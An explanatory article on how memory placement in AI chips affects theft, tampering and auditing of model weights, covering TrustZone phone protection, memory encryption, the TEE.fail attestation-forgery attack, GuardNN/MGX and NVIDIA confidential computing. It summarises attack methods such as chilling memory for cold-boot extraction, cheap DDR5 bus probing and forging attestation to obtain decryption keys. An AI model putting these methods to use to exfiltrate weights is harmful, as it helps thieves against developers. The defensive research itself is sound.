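# How chip architecture affects the inspection and protection of a deployed AI model's weights

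## Where a model's weights sit while it runs, and what controlling them means

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. Running the trained model to produce outputs, called inference, doesn't change the weights. A large language model has billions of them, and the chip that runs it has to keep them somewhere and fetch them constantly. Engineers choose where to keep them mainly for speed and cost, but the choice also affects who could copy the weights off the machine, whether anyone can check that the right ones are loaded, and whether the developer can change or withdraw them later.

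The policy research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. A developer who serves a model over the internet can refuse a request, close an account or switch the service off, but cannot do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in a summary of the same name that there are 38 meaningfully distinct ways to attack the weights, and that possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

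Weights are a definite object, which makes them easier to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and some of which can leak in a short conversation. No one can pass on 70 billion numbers that way. A thief has to get them out of a machine, so their security depends partly on how the machine holds them.

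### Why each word costs a trip through the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Inside the model the token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the vector by matrices of weights. For each number *y* in the result, the chip multiplies every input number *x* by its own weight *w* and adds up the products:

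*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a dense model, which applies all its layers in full to every token, the chip uses nearly every weight for one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't need it again until the next token. (The main exception is the table that turns tokens into vectors, from which the chip needs only one row at a time.) A dense model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token.

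That is not much arithmetic for a modern chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey, puts the NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, at roughly 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 140 billion operations take about 0.14 milliseconds. Fetching the weights from memory takes far longer. If each weight occupies one byte, the model is 70 GB. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB a second, so one full read takes about 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

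Dividing the memory's bandwidth (the bytes it delivers per second) by the size of the weights gives the greatest possible number of full passes per second. NVIDIA, in *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), gives that processor 8 TB/s, and 8,000 GB/s divided by 70 GB is about 114. Faster arithmetic would not raise this number at all. For the newer Rubin processor, NVIDIA gives up to 22 TB/s in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. At the other end, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts the main memory of an ordinary desktop or server at about 50 GB/s. The same division for all four gives:

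| Processor | Memory bandwidth | Most full passes per second over 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop or server CPU | 50 GB/s | 0.7 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 8 TB/s | 114 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 22 TB/s | 314 |

These are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that when models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered a single user, an L4, a slower NVIDIA card, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. Besides the weights, the chip has to read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens. For a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes up 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after 128,000.

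One pass can also produce many tokens, because a server can push vectors from many users through the same weights at once. At 114 passes a second, it then produces many more than 114 tokens a second in total. Mixture-of-experts models also change the calculation, because they divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. All the experts still have to stay in memory, though, so someone protecting the model has to protect all 46.7 billion weights.

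Designers are under pressure to move weights closer to the arithmetic to save energy as well as time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper from Google, compares an ordinary memory module that delivers 51 GB/s for 12 watts with a stack of high-bandwidth memory that delivers 1,638 GB/s for 40 watts. On those rough figures, reading 70 GB of weights once takes about 16 joules from the ordinary modules and 1.7 joules from the stacks. This pressure has little to do with security, but moving the weights changes security anyway.

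### Six places to keep weights

External DRAM, the main memory of phones, laptops and servers, is the farthest from the processor. It sits on separate chips, connected to the processor by a set of wires called a bus. It is cheap and has a large capacity, but it is slow to reach. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) puts a fetch from DRAM at roughly 200 processor cycles, compared with about 4 for the nearest cache on the processor.

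High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is also DRAM, but manufacturers stack the chips and mount the stacks in the same package as the processor, connected to it by very many short links. The stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison has 32 times the bandwidth of the ordinary module. Most large AI processors, including the NVIDIA ones in the table, use HBM.

In near-memory computing, the weights stay in memory and the vector is sent to them. Small processors in or beside the memory chips receive the vector from the main processor and send back the result. A vector is much smaller than a weight matrix, so far less data has to travel. Patel and Singh report that Samsung's version of HBM with built-in processors gives those processors 4.92 TB/s inside the memory, while the outside connection carries 1.23 TB/s. Papers use the terms for these designs inconsistently. Ma and Patterson reserve "near-memory"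 for processors on a separate piece of silicon and call the Samsung design "processing-in-memory"; they complain that other papers blur the two. The broader sense of near-memory computing covers both.

SRAM is fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Its main limitation is capacity, because it needs far more area per bit than DRAM. A chip from the company Groq has about 80 TB/s of bandwidth but only 230 MB of SRAM, and Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-weight model takes roughly 576 such chips. Cerebras, another chip company, gets 44 GB by making a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough for language models, and point out that both companies later had to add external DRAM. A security argument that relies on the weights never leaving the chip can therefore fail if the model is too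 large for the chip's SRAM.

In compute-in-memory chips, the array that stores the weights also multiplies them by the inputs. The array is usually a crossbar, a grid with a memory cell at each crossing. The chip applies the input vector as voltages along the rows, each cell passes a current that depends on its weight, and the currents add up along the columns. The chip doesn't have to read the weights out first, whereas in near-memory designs a processor still fetches each weight from the array next to it. The cells can be SRAM or resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a value as an electrical resistance.

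Finally, the manufacturer can build the weights into the chip's wiring, as Taalas has done with its HC1, so there is no separate memory to load.

Real machines often keep weights in several of these places at once. Before the weights reach HBM, they have usually been on a disk, crossed a network and passed through the server's main memory, and a copy may remain at each stop. Some machines also keep loading weights while the model runs, because the model is too big for memory. For such models, *LazyWeights* (2026), which deals with small devices, adds to the time per pass the number of bytes fetched from storage divided by storage's much lower speed. Some weights then cross the slowest and most exposed connection again with every token.

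### Inspecting and restricting

Controlling a model's weights can mean inspecting them, restricting their use, or both. A developer can inspect weights by logging which ones a machine loads and uses, or by auditing them to check that they are the ones it approved and that nobody has altered them. Inspection provides information but does not by itself prevent anything. To restrict the weights, a developer can encrypt them or limit who can copy, change or run them. A machine can enforce these restrictions perfectly without revealing to outsiders which model it runs.

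What controlling the weights means also depends on which party is involved. The developer trained the model. The operator owns or runs the machine, and may be a cloud company, a customer with its own servers, or a person with a phone. The user sends the questions and reads the answers. On a phone, the user and operator are the same person. The thief wants a copy of the weights, and may be an outsider or a member of the operator's staff with a valid password.

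Access that lets one party inspect a model's weights can let another steal them. If a chip has a port through which an auditor can read out every weight and compare it with the approved file, anyone who gains control of the port can take the whole model. If the developer instead encrypts everything so that the operator never sees a readable weight, theft becomes harder for the operator's staff, but inspection also becomes harder for an honest operator who wants to know what is running on its own hardware and for a regulator who visits the data centre. Users may welcome proof that they are talking to the approved model but object to a log that also records their questions.

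### Some terms from computer security

Part of the conflict goes away if the auditor can check the weights without seeing them, which a hash makes possible. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. The developer publishes the hash of the approved weights, the machine computes the hash of the weights it holds, and the auditor compares the two. A match shows that the machine holds the approved weights, but not that they are safe or that the machine used them for any particular answer.

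An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble data and unscramble it again. Encrypting 70 GB of weights with a 256-bit key reduces what must be kept secret to 32 bytes. However, a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them. (Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing directly on scrambled data, but it takes far more computation.) Since every token needs nearly every weight, the chip has to decrypt weights as fast as the memory delivers them. The common cipher AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a chip that decrypted everything arriving at 8 TB/s would have to process 500 billion blocks a second. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of hardware attacks and defences, notes that many decryption circuits working in parallel can match a fast memory, but that they use significant chip area and energy.

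The machine that computes the hash and holds the key must itself be verified. A root of trust is the part of a device that everything else relies on and that nothing else in the device can check. It is typically a small piece of unchangeable code and a key that the manufacturer installed at the factory. The root of trust checks the first piece of software before letting it run, that software checks the next piece, and so on. Attestation lets people elsewhere verify the device too. The hardware signs a report of which device and which software are running, and the recipient verifies the signature with the manufacturer's help. Depending on the design, the report may also cover the weights.

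A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator and operating system cannot read or alter what is inside. Confidential computing means running a workload in a TEE and encrypting any data that leave it. SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's study in 2024, lists confidential computing among the measures RAND thinks should be standard for AI models. NVIDIA builds it into its recent data-centre processors.

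These measures protect the data, but a chip can still leak information about it through side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as the power the chip draws, the radio waves it gives off or the time it takes. Encrypting memory does not remove all of these traces. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that work out the number and size of a model's layers by watching only the addresses a chip requests, not the contents. Recovering the weights is much harder, because there are so many of them and because many arithmetic units run at once and blur each other's traces. Lee and colleagues cite one attempt on a commercial chip for small devices that did not fully succeed even with very basic networks.

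### Four questions to ask of a chip

When a model's weights are stored in external DRAM, they cross a bus at every pass, and a person with physical access can attach equipment to the bus and read or modify the traffic. Memory in the same package as the processor, such as HBM, is harder to get at. Lee and colleagues report that some security analyses therefore treat HBM as trustworthy, like the processor itself. This is an assumption about what an attacker can do, and it is reasonable to worry about relying on it to protect a valuable model.

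Weights held in DRAM or SRAM are lost when the power goes off, but not immediately. Lee and colleagues describe an attack in which one group chilled the memory of a commercial AI device to make the data fade more slowly, forced an abnormal restart, read out what was left and repaired the errors until they had a working copy of the model. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power, so an attacker has no deadline and can take the time to remove the packaging and probe the cells. Data centres may use more of this memory to improve performance. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash, which is non-volatile, the way HBM stacks DRAM, because weights do not change during inference.

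Can anyone read them back exactly? An auditor who relies on hashes needs every bit, because a nearly correct copy gives an entirely different fingerprint. That may sound too strict for neural networks, which usually shrug off a little random noise. But Lee and colleagues cite work in which flipping 10 to 20 well-chosen bits reduced a network to random guessing, and another experiment that flipped about 20 bits in DRAM within 100 seconds without touching the memory physically. An audit that tolerated small differences would miss both. A thief is less fussy than an auditor, since an approximate copy may work well enough to be worth stealing. (Choosing the bits generally requires knowing the weights, so a leak can also prepare the ground for sabotage.)

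Rewritable weights let the developer correct a fault, replace the model or erase it, but they also let an intruder tamper with it. Tampering lasts because a chip that only runs a model does not normally update the weights, so a corrupted bit affects every later answer unless something detects it. Weights in fixed wiring are safe from that kind of alteration, but a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in them cannot replace the weights and has to get the chips back or get people to stop using them.

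## Weights in ordinary memory: phones, servers and the TEE.fail result

A thief can read weights in DRAM by running a program on the machine that accesses their addresses, or by opening the case and reading the bus or the memory chips directly. Access control stops the program, because hardware checks each request and blocks those from software or devices with no right to the address. It doesn't stop someone from reading the bus. For that, the memory controller, the circuit that handles traffic between the processor and DRAM, can encrypt data on the way out and decrypt them on the way back, so the bus carries only ciphertext. But the controller also decrypts for any program with permission to read, so encryption doesn't replace access control. Phones rely mainly on access control, while the newer trusted execution environments on servers combine it with encryption.

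### Access control on a phone

A model that runs on a phone can use personal data without sending it to a server, and it answers without a network delay, but the phone's owner holds a complete copy of the weights. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected. Other apps encrypt the model file, but anyone who takes over the operating system can still copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

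Their system, TZ-LLM, runs the model under TrustZone, an isolation feature of Arm processors common on mobile devices. TrustZone divides the machine into a normal side, with the usual operating system and apps, and a secure side, with a very small operating system and a few trusted programs. A filter in front of the memory blocks any request from the normal side to a secure address. It also blocks devices that read memory without going through the processor, unless the secure side has cleared them.

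The main difficulty is finding enough memory. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3 8B takes up about 8 GB, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB in total. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for apps, so the secure side has to take memory when a question arrives and release it afterwards. But TrustZone's filter can protect only eight regions, each a continuous block of addresses, and the free memory on a running phone is scattered in small pieces. The normal operating system first has to move other programs' data to clear a large enough block, which took up to 4.2 seconds in the researchers' tests. Starting the inference software took another 2.3 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Including the time to read the file from flash storage, the total delay before the model started work on a question was 11.6 seconds.

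TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading later layers while the processor works on earlier ones, which is possible because a model uses its layers in a fixed order. For each group of layers, the normal operating system allocates memory next to the secure region and copies the encrypted weights into it. The secure side checks that the new memory adjoins the old, extends the protected region over it, and only then decrypts the weights. After the model answers, the secure side erases and returns memory from the far end of the region, so the region stays in one piece. If apps don't need the space, it keeps the early layers so that the next question can start at once.

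The key that decrypts the weights is stored encrypted on the phone, and only the secure operating system can decrypt it. TZ-LLM also checks the loaded file against checksums, because the normal operating system reads the file and could return different data.

The model also needs the neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit for the arithmetic of neural networks. The ordinary processor alone took 164 seconds to process a 512-token question, and the NPU made this step 12.5 times faster. Photo and camera apps on the normal side use the same NPU. Its complete driver, the software that operates it, has about 60,000 lines, which is a lot of code to trust with the weights. Restarting a driver each time the NPU passes between the two sides takes 32 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues therefore leave scheduling and power management on the normal side and give the secure side a driver of about 1,000 lines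 that only starts the model's jobs and handles their completion.

When one of the model's jobs is due to run, the small driver cuts off the normal side's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any job still running to finish, and then allows the NPU to read secure memory. Without this order, an app's earlier job could still be running when the NPU gained access, and could copy the weights out.

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with 16 GB of memory, rather than on a phone. They used four models with 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights each.

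| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TrustZone version without these improvements | 76–91% shorter | 0.9–23% higher |
| No protection, weights loaded from flash for each question | 5–28% longer | 1.3–4.9% lower |
| No protection, weights already in memory, 512-token question | 13–19% longer | 1.3–4.9% lower |

The last row shows a somewhat favorable case, because a long question gives the system time to load weights in the background. With short questions, the wait was up to 8.5 times as long as with the weights already in memory. Keeping some layers loaded shortens the wait but leaves less memory for the apps. TZ-LLM is also poorly suited to mixture-of-experts models, because it loads every expert in advance, including those the question doesn't need.

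TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on it from the threats they consider. This is a considerable exclusion for a phone, because the owner has unlimited physical access to the hardware. TZ-LLM should stop malicious apps and people who take over the normal operating system, but someone with laboratory equipment could chill or probe the memory to read the weights. Wang and colleagues expect future Arm processors with memory encryption to close this gap.

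Other designs keep only some weights on the secure side, disguise the rest, and let the normal side's accelerator work on the disguised ones. This saves secure memory, but Wang and colleagues point to attacks that use a public pretrained model to defeat the disguise. Lee and colleagues describe similar shortcuts for external memory, such as encrypting only the most important weights, or shuffling the rows and columns of a matrix and keeping the order secret. These add little overhead but often have no theoretical guarantee.

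### Encrypting what crosses the bus

The simplest way to encrypt memory is deterministic, meaning the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the value. If a program writes 5 to an address, then 8, then 5 again, the first and last ciphertexts are identical. Someone watching the memory bus cannot read the number directly but can see that the same value has returned. If the address only ever holds a few values, the observer may be able to work out which ciphertext stands for which value.

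This leak reveals little about weights, because a machine that runs a model writes them once and then only reads them, and the same weight at two different addresses produces two different ciphertexts. The leak is more serious for small secrets that a program handles repeatedly in a predictable way, and cryptographic keys are the main example.

Counter-mode encryption removes the repetition by giving each block of memory a version number that goes up at every write. The controller encrypts the address and version number together to make a pad, a string of random-looking bits, and combines it with the data:

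*ciphertext* = *data* ⊕ AES(*key*; *address*, *version*)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which flips each bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1. Applying the same pad again restores the data. The two 5s now get different pads, so their ciphertexts look unrelated. Counter mode is fast because the controller can prepare the pad while the data are still on their way from memory. But the controller must never use a pad twice, because an attacker could then XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the original data without the key.

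The controller therefore needs the right version number for every block. Intel's original SGX, a TEE for individual programs, used a 7-byte version number for each 64-byte block, which added 11% to storage and traffic. For 70 GB of weights, the version numbers would take up 7.7 GB. They don't fit on the processor, so they also have to be stored in DRAM, where an attacker can reach them.

Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from changing the data. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, and a few well-chosen flips can ruin a network. To detect changes, the controller stores each block with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code calculated with a secret key from the data, the address and the version number. An attacker who alters the data can't produce the matching code without the key.

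An attacker can still save an old block with its version number and MAC, and later put all three back. They match each other, so the check passes. An integrity tree prevents this. The controller calculates codes over groups of version numbers, then codes over groups of those codes, and so on up to a single root, which stays on the chip. Restoring an old version number causes a mismatch somewhere on the way up. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) simulated a tree in which six levels covered 8 GB and each further level covered eight times as much, so 70 GB would need eight levels.

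Reading these extra numbers takes bandwidth, which a language model is already short of. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022), the later and fuller version of the same work, simulated general-purpose protection on neural-network accelerators. Memory traffic during inference rose by 36% on average, and the protection slowed neural networks by 28% across inference and training. Processors usually keep recently checked numbers in a cache to avoid fetching them again, but that helps little when a model reads gigabytes of weights before returning to the first one.

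*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how encrypted memory grew from 512 MB in SGX's client version to 1 TB on servers, in a redesign that dropped integrity and replay protection and switched to deterministic encryption. At SGX's old ratio, version numbers for 1 TB would take up about 110 GB, so it is easy to see why the designers dropped them.

### What TEE.fail exposed

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company called van Schaik announced that they had used this weakness to extract keys from current server processors. They placed a probe between a memory module and the computer and recorded encrypted traffic on DDR5, the current type of server memory. Previous work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

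*TEE.fail* (2025) demonstrated the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's security notice also lists fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only on older systems with DDR4 memory. An attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a dishonest operator has both.

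The most damaging key the researchers extracted was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which a machine uses to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. They took it from a machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign any report for SGX or for TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, on behalf of software that ran without protection. On AMD's processors, they recovered signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides the ciphertext from the software managing the virtual machines, but not from someone reading the memory bus. The researchers also took a private key from a node of the Secret blockchain network, which gave them the network's master key.

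None of these keys belonged to a GPU, but Chuang and colleagues also used them to get around GPU attestation. A GPU that supports confidential computing signs its own report, and a remote user also relies on a report from the server's main processor. Because the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running outside any TEE.

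Forged attestation reports are probably a worse threat to a developer than someone recording the weights from the bus. A developer might send encrypted weights to a customer's server and release the decryption key only after checking the attestation report. With a forged report, an attacker can have the key delivered to an unprotected machine and copy the decrypted weights there. That machine need not be the one with the probe, because the stolen Intel key can sign reports for any processor. Forgery also harms inspection, since an auditor could receive a valid signature on a false statement about which model is running. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a short notice about the work, lists the training of proprietary AI models among the existing uses of TEEs.

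Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same view. Security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks require physical access but argues that TEEs are supposed to resist exactly this threat.

How well a TEE protects the weights depends largely on who has the machine. If a developer rents servers from a large cloud company with guarded buildings, the remaining threats are mostly hackers and other customers, and Intel's position is reasonable. If the weights go to a customer's own server room, the customer is a possible thief, and a TEE designed for an honest owner is a poor defence. The manufacturers had said that their TEEs do not fully protect against physical access, so services that accepted any machine with a valid report, regardless of location,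 were relying on protection the manufacturers had not promised.

A software update won't fix the processors already in use. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Some services have instead begun to check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. Either check would make TEE.fail much harder to use against a developer, but it also requires trusting the people who guard the building, and many customers adopted TEEs to avoid having to trust them.

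### Deriving the counters on the chip

A general-purpose processor has to store version numbers because it cannot predict how often a program will write to each block. An accelerator running a neural network writes to memory in a planned sequence, so it can calculate the version numbers instead. Researchers at Cornell University based two designs on this idea, MGX and GuardNN.

The weights are the easiest part to protect because inference never changes them, so they can all share one version number. The pads still differ because each block has its own address. MGX keeps the version number on the chip and increases it when the weights change. For 70 GB of weights, a single 8-byte number replaces 7.7 GB of version numbers. Hua and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that reads never affect a version number, however irregular they are. A mixture-of-experts model, which selects its experts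 as it runs, should therefore be no harder to protect.

The accelerator does need the plan for the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, because it keeps overwriting them. In the simplest case, MGX computes their version number from the layer number and the count of inputs so far. If a layer writes its output in several rounds, the program on the accelerator counts the rounds too. Either way, it can compute the same version number again when it reads the data back. Hua and colleagues calculate in the 2022 paper that an accelerator processing 1,000 inputs a second through a 1,000-layer network could run for 280,000 years before it ran out of 64-bit version numbers.

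Since the version numbers never go into DRAM, an attacker cannot restore old ones, and the accelerator doesn't need the integrity tree. It still has to store MACs in DRAM, but accelerators fetch data in large pieces, so one 8-byte MAC can cover 512 bytes instead of 64. The MACs add 1.6% to the memory the weights take up, or about 1.1 GB for 70 GB of weights.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea in an accelerator that does not trust the server's main processor at all. The 2022 version of MGX, by contrast, assumes that this processor has a sound TEE, which looks much less safe to assume since TEE.fail. In GuardNN, the main processor still decides which operations to run and supplies the version numbers for reading intermediate results. But no instruction makes the accelerator output secret data unencrypted, and if the processor supplies wrong version numbers, the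 accelerator decrypts the data into nonsense and nothing leaks.

| Design and test | General-purpose protection | Derived counters |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, encryption and integrity, simulated | 28% slower | 4% slower |
| GuardNN, encryption and integrity, simulated inference | 25% slower | about 5% slower |
| GuardNN, encryption only, working prototype | not tested | up to 3.1% slower |

(The text of the GuardNN paper gives its average overhead as "1.05%". This looks like a slip for a ratio of 1.05, since the paper reports a 5% overhead for one of the same networks elsewhere.)

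GuardNN can also give an auditor evidence linking the weights to a particular answer, which a hash of the weights alone cannot provide. With integrity protection switched on, GuardNN hashes the weights and the input as they arrive, keeps a running hash of the instructions it carries out, and signs these hashes together with a hash of the output. A user can check the signature to confirm that this accelerator produced this output from those weights. Signing took 4.8 milliseconds on the prototype, which was built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The FPGA could not securely attest its own configuration, so the prototype shows that the functions work but not that an attacker would be unable to bypass them.

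The tests also mostly used image classifiers, along with systems such as BERT, an older language model that, unlike today's large language models, doesn't write text token by token. When the 2020 MgX paper cut the simulated memory bandwidth, general-purpose protection slowed the networks significantly more, because they spent more of their time waiting for memory. A language model that answers a single user waits for memory nearly all the time, so derived counters would probably save even more time there.

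They don't remove the work of decryption, though. The GuardNN paper (Hua et al.) estimates that Google's first AI processor, with a memory bandwidth of 34 GB/s, would need 344 small AES circuits, taking up 0.3% of its area and 1.8% of its power. A modern data-centre processor with 8 TB/s has 235 times the bandwidth. Scaled up in proportion, the circuits would occupy about 250 square millimetres and draw about 310 watts. Newer manufacturing would shrink both figures considerably, but the estimate shows why a low overhead on slow memory won't necessarily stay low on fast memory.

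### Later designs

TNPU, which another group developed at about the same time, keeps a table of version numbers in the secure memory of the server's main processor and protects the table with a tree. *Seculator* (2022) compares TNPU with GuardNN and proposes a further design. The paper also criticises the use of 512-byte blocks for MACs, because they force each layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, and layers often use different orders.

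If the blocks don't line up with what a layer needs, the accelerator has to fetch extra data just to check the MAC. Lee and colleagues report that later work improved performance by up to 33% on the same accelerator by searching all possible block arrangements for the best one. Misalignment is mainly a problem for intermediate results, which one layer writes and another reads. In most models, each set of weights belongs to a single layer, so the developer can arrange the weights in suitable blocks before loading them.

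*SoftVN* (2022) applies the idea to general-purpose processors by letting software supply the version numbers for large data structures that it accesses in a simple pattern. Weights fit that description well. A server processor built this way could have counters for a large model without storing billions of them, but it would need different memory-protection hardware, which Intel cannot add to processors it has already sold.

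The regular access pattern also helps an attacker work out a model's layers from the addresses alone, because the accelerator writes each layer's results and then reads them back for the next. GuardNN treats the model's structure as public and does not hide it. Oblivious RAM can hide it by making the visible pattern independent of the real one, but this adds a great deal of delay and traffic. Lee and colleagues describe methods with less overhead, which mix up the accesses around the boundary between two layers, split one layer into several, or add dummy requests. In tests, attackers who relied on the disguised pattern reconstructed the wrong structure and ended up with a worse model than the original.

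## Weights beside the processor: NVIDIA's confidential computing

Most large models run on GPUs, which keep the weights in HBM. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. It kept the feature in the Blackwell generation (B100, B200 and B300) and in Vera Rubin, which pairs Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's own server processors.

NVIDIA publishes little detail about how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together a fuller account of the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They read the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

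### From an encrypted file to GPU memory

When a developer sends an encrypted file of weights to a rented server, the GPU cannot protect the weights alone. The server's main processor must first use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts with a temporary key. The developer's software decrypts the file there only after the GPU has started correctly and proved its identity.

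Four kinds of circuit on the GPU share the security work:

| Circuit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's software before it runs |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the virtual machine |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up the protected memory, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands and erases memory |
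| Copy engines | Decrypt data entering the protected memory and encrypt data leaving it |

The GSP's firmware, its control software, comes with the driver and carries NVIDIA's signature. The driver puts it in ordinary memory, where the operator could alter it. The FSP copies in a small starter program before checking its signature, so that nobody can swap the program after the check. The starter program then copies in the GSP's main firmware, checks it, and runs it. The FSP's own firmware has to pass a check by permanent code in the chip and, on some boards, another by a separate root-of-trust chip.

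The GSP and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Six protect exchanges with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which use different keys for incoming and outgoing data.

Normally, a server's administrator can access the GPU's memory and control registers (small stores that hold its settings) over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and a GPU. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access to the protected memory and to most registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100 to see what was still visible. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values.

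The virtual machine also has to verify that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a key for signing attestation reports. Each report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, though not of the model, which isn't on the GPU yet. A program in the virtual machine checks the signature and traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. Then it checks with NVIDIA that no certificate has been revoked and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values.

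According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a remote service checks the GPU's report together with one from the main processor. If both pass, the developer can send the virtual machine the key to decrypt the weights. An attacker who can forge the processor's report, as in TEE.fail, could obtain that key.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the file, but the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly. The driver therefore re-encrypts the weights with a session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. A copy engine fetches the weights, checks that nobody has changed them, decrypts them and writes them into the compute protected region, the part of HBM behind the firewall. Both sides advance a counter with each transfer, so the check also rejects old ciphertext that an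 attacker resends.

The weights then stay in the protected region, and the arithmetic units read them at full speed. Once an arithmetic unit has accessed this region, the GPU stops it from accessing memory elsewhere. Data can leave the region only through circuits that encrypt it.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a more direct route without the bounce buffer. The hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe connection itself, and the GPU becomes part of the virtual machine's trusted area. The main processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this.

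### What outsiders could not verify

Much of this account is inference, because the GPU's firmware is closed. In a conference talk, NVIDIA's engineers said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues could not tell which is right. They think the discrepancy doesn't matter for security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. They are more concerned about the 1,042 readable registers, because NVIDIA has not published what most registers do.

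The biggest gap concerns the transfer of the weights themselves. Applications load weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, whose transfer code is also closed. The researchers saw this code collect the session keys but not what it did with them, so they present their description of this step as reasoned speculation. Later evidence supports their description. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB out of a GPU and recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption routine, covering 8.44 GiB in total. Bulk data leaving a GPU therefore seems to cross the link encrypted, and the weights going in probably do too.

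Gu and colleagues also found several leaks, which they reported to NVIDIA. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including the markers that show which command comes next. An attacker who controls the server can track the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The time a large transfer takes also reveals something about its size.

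None of these leaks reveals a weight, but another flaw matters to a developer who wants to withdraw a model from a rented GPU. The driver signs its commands to erase memory, so an attacker cannot alter them, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected. An operator might therefore be able to make an unfinished erasure look complete. SEC2 provides a further safeguard because it can reset the GPU and wipe the memory before the rest of the server can access it.

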